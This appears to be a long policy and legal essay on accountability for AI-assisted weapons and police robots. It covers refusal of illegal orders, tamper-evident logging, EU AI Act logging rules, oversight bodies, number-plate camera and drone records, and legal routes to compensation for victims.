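People often obey terrible orders even when they could safely refuse. In July 1942 a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men received orders to shoot Jewish women, children and old people in Józefów, in occupied Poland. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen men accepted his offer at once. Others dropped out later, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

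Refusal can also help a coup. When right-wing troops marched into Berlin in March 1920, German army leaders refused to fight them, and the elected government fled. The coup failed within days because millions of workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly treat workers outside government as a safeguard that automation could weaken.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not protect itself and can hold fire until it is sure. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor", software that blocks a proposed attack unless it satisfies rules drawn from the laws of war. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians.

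The survey supports his view that human conduct is a low standard to beat. His evidence about machines is much weaker, because he tested the governor in simulations, and it depends on other software to tell fighters from civilians. He also focuses mostly on soldiers who break their commanders' rules, while in the coup scenario the commander orders the crime. Robots could commit fewer crimes than soldiers in every ordinary battle and still be more dangerous in a coup, because whoever controls their software can remove the governor from all of them at once.

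### Who writes the rules for refusal

A weapon that can refuse orders gives power to whoever decides what it will refuse. If a company decides, its executives hold that power without having been chosen by voters, which was the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate basis for refusals than a developer's own values. That argument is strong in a democracy, but in a dictatorship the law may require the arrest of peaceful critics, and a system that follows the law would help arrest them.

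During a coup, even a democracy's law may not make clear whose orders are valid. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice president had taken over, as the constitution allowed in such a case. Yeltsin declared their orders illegal. An automated force would have had to decide whether Gorbachev was really ill and whose orders to follow, perhaps while the plotters controlled much of the news it received.

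The designers of an automated force could program it to stand down whenever two authorities gave conflicting orders. That rule would probably have kept such a force from attacking the Russian parliament in 1993. It would also let plotters disarm an elected government by creating a rival authority, or by forging a court order that the system accepted as real.

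## How outsiders find out what a system did

A soldier who receives an illegal order can describe it afterwards to a court or a reporter. When software does the soldier's job, investigators depend much more on what the system recorded and who is allowed to read those records.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose police stop a woman because a camera has matched her face with a watchlist photograph. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need:

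- the sensor input, here the video frame behind the alert;
- the software version and its settings, including the threshold;
- the watchlist or target entry, with its source and the date somebody last checked it;
- the software's recommendation and score, with the time;
- the human decision, with the officer's name and the time;
- the action, here the stop;
- the outcome, including whether she was the right person.

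Testers cannot rerun the image on the same system unless they know the software version. Without both times, nobody can tell whether the officer studied the two faces for a minute or for two seconds before pressing a button. For police robots, the Policing Project recommends that police automatically log operators' commands and disclose how they used the robot in each deployment, what data it collected and how the incident ended.

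The US military seems to lack part of this record for its airstrikes. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites the same night. The military had already investigated al-Rawi's death and accepted that it had killed him by mistake when reporters later asked whether AI had contributed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. By 2025 the US agency that adopted Project Maven was putting a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, so copying that label into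 each strike's file should take little work.

### Logs that expose later changes

An owner who fears a lawsuit may be tempted to edit the log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by using a hash function, *H*, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. A small change to the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find other data that gives the same one. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

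h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry and h(i) is its hash. A toy version adds the previous hash to the time of the entry, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. In the warehouse yard, the robot gives its warning at 21:06, and the previous hash is 6816. The sum of 6816 and 2106 is 8922, its square is 79,602,084, and the new hash is 2084.

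| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes the warning to 21:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04, camera detects a climber | 6816 | 6816 |
| 21:06, robot plays a warning | 2084 | 4241 |
| 21:07, robot releases pepper gel | 4481 | 7104 |

The edit would make it look as though the climber had two minutes to leave, not one. But an inspector who recalculates the chain gets 7104 at the end instead of the original log's 4481. Anyone could defeat this toy version, so real logs hash the full text of each entry with a much stronger function, such as SHA-256.

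The owner could also recalculate every hash after making the edit. To detect this, an outsider has to hold a copy of a recent hash, which reveals nothing about the entries. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps this way in 1991, and their company later printed a weekly hash in The New York Times, where nobody could change it unnoticed.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. If somebody switches off the log at 21:08 and the robot sprays a second person at 21:09, the three original hashes still match. If the system were set to write an entry every minute, the missing entries would reveal the gap, but not what happened during it. A false entry also passes the test as long as nobody changes it later.

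### Europe's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its use. For remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, the logs must show at least when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the images that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results.

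Article 12 does not require logs to record what those people decided, how long they took or what police did next. It does not require hash chains either. Keeping only the images that led to a match protects other passers-by but, like the Met's log, omits the people the system missed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people and software divide the work. Some staff involved in the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. A record of who was responsible for checking the intelligence's date might reveal that expectation, which a log of Maven's outputs would not show.

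The logging duty was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as police facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Act excludes military and national security systems, so the logging duty does not apply to them.

### Who can look, and who can stop a system

The powers in this table are mainly American and British, and they vary from place to place.

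| Who looks | What they can compel | What secrecy can block | Can they stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's files and staff interviews | The defence secretary can bar inquiries into some sensitive operations | No, only report |
| Congress | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Officials can resist, delay or answer only in classified sessions | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money |
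| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | The government can claim that disclosure would harm national security | Yes, by injunction |
| Britain's data regulator | Information, and access for audits | National security exemptions | Yes, it can order an organisation to stop processing data |
| Britain's biometrics commissioner | Very little on facial recognition | Whatever police choose not to share | No, only report |
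| Civilian police boards | Varies; some can subpoena records | Often personnel files and open investigations | Usually not, though some set police policy |
| Journalists | Public records, with a court's help if an agency refuses | Exemptions for investigations and national security | No, only publish |

Congress is the most powerful body on this list, but individual members have few of its powers. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). They could not compel an answer, because a subpoena generally needs the support of a committee's chair or majority.

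Courts can compel answers, but only after somebody sues. The Policing Project suggests that the law could require suppliers to be able to disable a robot that police use illegally, which would be a faster way to stop it. Someone outside the police department would then be able to stop the robot, though the remote link would carry the usual risks.

### Search logs from number-plate cameras

Journalists have had some of their best results with logs that police created for their own use. Officers have to type in a reason before they search Flock's number-plate network. The police department in Danville, Illinois, released its log in response to a public records request. Because the network is shared, the log included searches by departments across the country, with reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted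 more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no formal contract with Flock at the time.

Data from three police departments showed that the US border agency regularly searched over 80,000 Flock cameras, and one department had not realised it was sharing its cameras with the agency. Flock then paused all its federal pilot programmes, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Other logs showed that a California department had run a search about an "immigration protest", and that police elsewhere had searched California's cameras on behalf of ICE, which experts told 404 Media was illegal. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used search terms that stereotype Romani people, according to Techdirt. Search logs have also helped catch officers who allegedly stalked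 people.

A shared network is unusually easy to audit, because one member's log can show what another member did. 404 Media's article about Florida wildlife police who searched the cameras on behalf of ICE drew on a log from Ball State University in Indiana. But officers write the reason for each search themselves, so an officer who wants to hide an immigration search can type "investigation". Few governments make the logs easy to get, and many redact them, according to Have I Been Flocked, a website where drivers can check whether their plate appears in released logs. After these stories, officers also know that outsiders may read what they type, so future logs may be less revealing.

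### The Chula Vista drone videos

In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, the publisher of La Prensa San Diego, asked Chula Vista's police for a month of drone footage, excluding videos from ongoing investigations. The city refused to release any of it, arguing that every drone flight was an investigation, and he sued.

The city also had practical reasons. The request covered 537 videos totaling almost 92 hours, and a police manager estimated that staff would need about 20 hours to redact each hour of footage. That is roughly 229 working days for one person. Redaction protects people the drones film along the way.

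In *Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023), the California Court of Appeal rejected the blanket refusal and divided the footage into three categories. Police may withhold videos that belong to an investigation file, and videos of a suspected crime even if nobody opened a file. The third category covers flights to find out what help people need, such as after a call about a water leak or a mountain lion. These flights are not investigations, but the city could still withhold the videos if it showed that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. The court suggested that staff could sort the videos using call logs instead of watching them all.

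The city listed 356 videos, and Castañares disputed 37 of them. The trial judge watched those 37 and ordered the release of 25, some with faces or addresses blurred, according to La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025). The City of Chula Vista said in its *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares* (2025) that it believed at least part of the ruling was wrong. In August 2025, California's Supreme Court declined for a second time to hear the case, according to StateScoop's *Court rules California police must release drone footage not related to investigations*.

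A judge then ordered the city to pay $499,114 in legal fees and costs, according to La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case*. The city had already spent about $400,000 on its own lawyers by December 2023. The two sums come to about $36,000 for each released video. The newspaper's accounts describe nothing scandalous in the videos, one of which shows an unsuccessful drone search for a burning car.

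The ruling will probably matter more than the footage, because California police can no longer refuse every request for drone video without first sorting the footage. But the public learned more about the programme from data Chula Vista already published than from four years of litigation over one month of video. The city routinely published the time, place, route and purpose of each flight, the kind of data that WIRED analysed.

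California's equipment-approval law, AB 481, also makes police publish information without waiting for a request. Its clearest results so far came from draft policies, in the disputes over armed robots in Oakland and San Francisco. It is harder to find a case where the law's annual reports changed what police did. Police write those reports themselves, after the equipment is in use.

### Inspectors with fewer staff

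In the US military, two kinds of internal oversight lost much of their staff in 2025.

| Office | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Office that oversees weapons testing | 94 | 45, as ordered |

The first two rows come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which cites an unreleased Pentagon report and Central Command's chief. Officials told the outlet that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. In May 2026, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, Central Command's chief knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars had logged hundreds of incidents there. Many of its reports may be wrong or involve Israeli strikes, but someone has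 to check them to find out.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the military had been on track to start using a shared database of civilian harm on 1 October 2025 until the database's funding ended. The committee in charge of the wider programme had not met since December 2024. The inspector general also found older problems, including slow hiring and poor guidance from the committee, so the cuts do not explain every failure.

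The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure the department complies with federal law on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan was necessary, so the recommendation remained unresolved. Army Times (2026) reported that, at a hearing that month, a lawmaker told officials they were already breaking the law. An inspector general can make such a refusal public but can't overrule it.

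The Pentagon may hope that software can replace some of the lost work. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant developed by the center cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That could help a small team complete more assessments, but the figure doesn't measure how many schools or clinics the assessments missed.

The Pentagon's testing office gives a second opinion on whether weapons work, which matters especially for software that suppliers update often. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He argued in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. Two Democratic lawmakers called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg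 Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the individual services still run their own tests.

### Suspending a system after grave harm

Brian Hudson, an independent journalist, proposes a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus. The military would have to suspend a targeting system for comparable missions if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm involving it. An independent team would then review the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would publicly explain what the system had done. Hudson compares the rule to software companies' practice of halting new feature releases once a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has also recommended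 retesting or suspending military AI when its reliability or legality is in doubt. The House's draft defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps develop targets, but would not require an automatic pause.

The military would probably object mainly on grounds of speed. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, says AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it mid-war would have disrupted nearly the whole campaign. Staff working by hand might also make more mistakes. An enemy who knew the rule could fake evidence of a massacre, or put civilians near a target, to get the system switched off.

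These are good arguments against shutting down all of Maven, which also shows commanders where their own troops are, but they are weaker against a narrower pause. After Minab, the military could have stopped striking fixed sites until somebody had compared each one with a recent image. At ten minutes per site, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. That delay could matter for a missile launcher about to move, but much less for a building that has been there for years.

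The armed forces already accept pauses when their own people are at risk. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight airmen, the US military grounded all its Ospreys for about three months. The comparison is imperfect because the military was not fighting a major war at the time and had other aircraft.

Hudson's rule also depends on who decides whether the evidence is credible. A commander whose unit carried out the strike has a reason to say it isn't. An independent team could make a first decision within a few days, using satellite images and the strike's log, and lift the pause if the report proved false. Such a team would fit well in the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but the center would need more than nine people and permission to investigate.

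## Who answers when a system harms the wrong person

An investigation can establish what a system did without settling who deserves blame, who should be prosecuted or who should pay compensation, and those questions may have different answers. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning may deserve no blame, but her insurer may still have to compensate the person she hit.

### The responsibility gap

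People usually blame someone only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) applies these conditions to machines. He argues that an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house while being used normally, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

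This division fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted the wait, because the program had changed since it left the factory, and nobody in the building chose it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

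In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it later learns, any more than parents can control their grown children. The commander who sent it took a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that shells can miss. But the aircraft chooses its own targets, and Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to blame the commander as the weapon makes more of the choices. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because an army owes even its enemies someone who can answer for their deaths.

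Requiring a person to approve each attack only partly solves this problem. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may rely on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and have little time to check the labels. A reviewer who has 20 seconds and no other source of information may not meet Matthias's conditions for blame either.

The aircraft Sparrow imagines acts for its own reasons, possibly even revenge, and no weapon in use is known to do that. Many current systems also stop learning before delivery, because the supplier trains the model and then freezes it. A frozen model can still fail in situations nobody tested, but the supplier and the owner decide how much to test it.

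### Blame for the decision to deploy

Critics of the gap argument mostly trace blame to the decision to use the weapon. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for that decision and everything that follows from it. The philosopher Himmelreich argues that commanders control autonomous weapons enough to be responsible for the harm those weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the whole military chain of command.

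On this view, an unpredictable weapon makes the commander more culpable. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that nobody may lawfully or ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand, and that those who authorise it anyway remain morally culpable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the related legal point that a very unreliable weapon may be impossible to direct at a specific military objective, which would bring it under the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

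A commander may also be able to predict how many mistakes a system will make without knowing which targets will be wrong. If tests show that it misidentifies one person in 100, a commander who approves attacks on 2,000 people should expect about 20 of them to be the wrong people.

Some harm will remain even after everyone has taken proper care. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) describes how the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to a bridge collapse. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain conditions, and if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat a well-tested weapon's rare failures the same way. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller adds that human soldiers already make honest mistakes that are not crimes, so autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen this existing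 gap in responsibility.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She warns that armies can use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting process. The person who prepares a target can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame poor intelligence. Many people contribute to a wrongful death and each can blame somebody else, which is probably the bigger problem for today's systems.

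### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes the blame falls on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and made it worse by shutting off the remaining emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank, and the plant's managers had ignored long-standing problems with the filters that clogged that night.

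Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

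A police officer who confirms a false face match could be in a similar position. The log records the officer's name beside the decision, but it may not include the names of the people who chose the threshold and set the workload. Bo says it is not yet clear whether courts will misplace responsibility on operators of AI targeting systems in this way.

### Legal routes

The main routes differ in who can start a case and what they must prove.

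| Route | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Military, national or international prosecutors | A prohibited act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link | Most mistakes lack the required state of mind |
| Command responsibility | The same prosecutors | A subordinate's crime, which the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A weapon cannot commit a crime |
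| State responsibility | Usually another state | Conduct by the state that broke international law | Few courts have jurisdiction without the state's consent |
| US civil-rights suit | The victim or family | A state or local official violated a constitutional right | Qualified immunity |
| Negligence | The victim or family | Carelessness that caused the injury | Finding out who was careless, and limits on suing governments |
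| Product liability | The victim or family | A defect that caused the injury | Access to the software, and special protection for military suppliers |

#### War crimes and commanders

The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but the International Criminal Court's rules are stricter. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

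Software also makes the other elements harder to prove. If a weapon malfunctions and attacks the wrong people, it is unclear whether the attack counts as the commander's act. A programmer may have made the crucial choice years earlier, so a court would have to decide whether the programmer could have foreseen the death. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no war-crimes prosecution over an AI-enabled targeting system. She expects future cases to focus more on people who failed to supervise a system and on the risks they could foresee.

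In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo says that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can help prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that the people involved would struggle to deny all three. That may be too confident, because someone who believed an old record that labelled the site as military did not intend to attack a school. The argument for recklessness is stronger if somebody knew the record was old and went ahead anyway.

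Command responsibility, which holds commanders criminally responsible for crimes they failed to stop, doesn't close the gap. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains that the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a complete crime, including the mental element. A weapon has no intentions, and nobody can discipline it or send it for trial. The doctrine still covers a commander who ignores soldiers' crimes, including those they commit with autonomous weapons. A commander who personally orders an unlawful attack is responsible for the order, so prosecutors don't need the doctrine.

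#### Civil-rights suits

In the United States, victims can sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity protects the official unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which often means an earlier court had ruled on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after a police dog injured him. A court had already ruled that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but this man had been sitting with his arms raised, and the judges found the earlier case too different. New robots will keep creating situations that no court has ruled on, so the first people they harm may lose even when police broke the law.

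Cities and school districts do not get qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Suing federal agents, such as immigration officers, is even harder because the Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of constitutional claims for damages against them.

#### Suppliers and military contractors

A victim can sue a supplier for negligence, or argue that its product was defective. A common test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that the maker of a police robot should share the liability if it could foresee misuse and left out a lock that required a supervisor's approval.

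The supplier usually holds the evidence about the software that a victim needs. The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly covers software and lets courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

Suppliers of military equipment have an extra defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards against the water. A jury awarded his family $725,000, but the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the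 contractor knew about.

The defence makes sense for a hatch whose design the military chose. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody specifies which patterns it will learn. A supplier could argue that the army tested and approved the model, while a victim could reply that an accuracy target is not a precise design. The defence would probably not help a company that sells drones to schools, because the federal government does not design or approve them.

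### What victims have received

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a watch theft, and held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that officers could not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a photo line-up conducted directly after one. Aurora paid more than six times as much to the family its police had held at gunpoint.

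Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit was less successful. Detroit police arrested her in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The victim had picked her picture from a line-up after a facial recognition search produced her name. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed her case, ruling that she had not shown the detective lacked probable cause. A false match can therefore lead a witness to make a mistaken identification that protects the police in court.

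Settlements get money to victims sooner than a trial would, but they rarely produce a ruling on the law. This leaves later victims with fewer precedents to cite when they have to show that a right was clearly established.

### A false alarm at a school

In an invented case, a company in Texas flies pepper-gel drones at a Florida high school. A teacher mistakes the crash of a falling stack of metal chairs for gunfire and presses the panic button. The pilot sees a 16-year-old girl, Maya, running down a hallway with a black camera tripod. He orders her to drop it, but she can't make out the words over the siren. He rams her with a drone at 50 mph, and she loses sight in one eye.

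Maya could sue the pilot for negligence or battery. He would reply that he was defending other pupils and made a reasonable mistake. A jury that saw the recording might forgive a two-second decision in poor light but not one that followed ten seconds of clear video. To convict him of a crime, prosecutors would probably need to show recklessness or worse, and an honest mistake in an apparent shooting would rarely qualify. Even if Maya won, the pilot might not have enough money to pay her.

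Maya would do better to sue the company. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so she would not have to prove that the managers were careless too. She could also argue that the drone's design was defective if it could ram someone before anyone on site had confirmed a shooter. The company might claim to be the school district's agent and ask to share its legal protections, so their contract would matter a great deal.

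The district could argue that buying the drones was a policy decision, for which governments are usually immune. A claim that it failed to train staff or provide a way to cancel a false alarm would be stronger. But Florida limits negligence damages against public bodies. In 2010 it set the limit at $200,000 per person, and paying more requires an act of the legislature. A civil-rights claim would avoid that limit, but Maya would have to show that the district's own policy caused the violation.

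The sheriff's liability depends mainly on what the deputies did. If a deputy told the pilot to strike, Maya could sue the deputy, who would claim qualified immunity because no court had ruled on a similar case. If the deputy did not answer the radio, a constitutional claim would probably fail, since officials generally have no constitutional duty to protect people from others.

Maya's legal claim also depends on whom the pilot meant to hit. If he aimed at her because he mistook her for a gunman, a court could treat the ramming as an unreasonable seizure. If he aimed at somebody else and hit her by accident, she would probably have to show that his conduct "shocks the conscience", which is much harder. Both claims would require a court to find that he was acting for the government, and courts have not settled whether he would then have qualified immunity. The Supreme Court denied it to guards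 at a private prison but granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation.

If a jury values Maya's injuries at $2 million and assigns 80% of the fault to the company and 20% to the district, the company owes $1.6 million and the district $400,000. The limit on damages reduces the district's payment to $200,000. If the company has $1 million of insurance and no other assets, Maya receives $1.2 million before legal fees.

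### A mistaken strike abroad

If Maya's school were in another country and an American missile hit it by mistake, her family would have far fewer options. US law does not let people sue the government for injuries that occur abroad or arise from wartime combat. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 without deciding whether the link was real, because it held that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack.

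Courts in the family's own country would usually have to respect American state immunity, and *Boyle* might protect the weapon's supplier. The International Criminal Court can generally hear a case only if the crime happened in a member state or the suspect is a national of one. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court has no automatic jurisdiction over the Minab strike, though Iran could accept its jurisdiction.

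Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do and must make reparation if their conduct broke international law, even if no court could convict any soldier. This largely avoids the philosophical problem of finding a responsible individual, but victims usually need their government to bring the claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability.

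Iran would find it harder to bring such a case now. The court can hear a dispute only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction, and one of the treaties Iran relied on for the airliner case ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew from it.

That leaves voluntary payments, which an army can offer without admitting fault. After the Kunduz attack, the US military offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Williams received 50 times as much for a wrongful arrest as a Kunduz family received for a death, largely because he could take Detroit to court.

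### Proposed remedies

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim must show that a system caused the injury but need not prove that anyone was careless. Sinclair (2018) proposes strict liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*. The same rule could cover serious injuries such as Maya's. Legislators would have to define an error, for example as force used against someone who posed no threat. Otherwise, the rule might also compensate a real gunman.

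Strict liability can also encourage suppliers to build safer systems. If 1,000 schools with drones have two serious wrongful injuries a year between them, each costing $500,000, the average annual cost is $1,000 per school. A safety lock that halves the injuries would save $500 per school each year, so it is worth buying at $300. But if only one victim in five wins compensation because the others can't prove their case, the supplier saves just $100 per school by preventing those injuries, and may decide against the lock.

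Whoever pays for the harm should also have some control over the risk. Isaacs and colleagues suggest holding police liable when they deliberately use a robot for a harmful purpose, and presuming the supplier liable when a robot malfunctions. If a robot completes a proper task in a dangerous way, they suggest both might be held liable. They argue that police operators should bear more liability as automation increases, since otherwise a department could reduce its liability by supervising its robots less.

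#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance ensures that a supplier can pay. At the hypothetical rate of two injuries a year, the basic cost would be $1,000 per school, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A 1,700-pupil school that pays $96 per pupil for its drones spends about $163,000 a year, so insurance would add less than 1%. Insurers might also demand incident logs and charge more for systems that raise too many false alarms. But they have little data on rare events, so early prices could be badly wrong, and an insured company may take fewer precautions if doing so doesn't raise its premium.

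#### A named responsible officer

An army or police force could require one officer to sign for each system before anyone uses it. Oimann describes a proposal in which people knowingly accept responsibility in advance for what military robots do. Victims would then know who is responsible, and the officer would have a strong reason to ask hard questions. But signing may also create a moral crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, especially if a junior officer has to sign for a system whose training data and budget somebody else controls. The officer should be able to refuse deployment, demand more testing and suspend the system, and the log should record any superior who overrules them.

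#### A compensation fund

Isaacs and colleagues also propose a way to compensate victims of police robots outside the courts. The United States already has such a scheme for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents on most doses and more on combined vaccines. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. A similar fund for automated security systems could help people who cannot overcome qualified immunity or work out which company caused a failure. The levy on each owner should rise with that owner's record of harm, because a flat levy would make careful owners subsidise careless ones.

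An international fund could do even more for victims of mistaken strikes, because most of them cannot sue. States would have to agree to pay into it and let an independent assessor review claims, which armed forces may resist for secrecy reasons. Oimann also warns that money does not satisfy people who want someone to answer for what happened. Governments could pay families promptly without making them give up the right to an investigation, and prosecutors could still pursue anyone who acted recklessly or knowingly.
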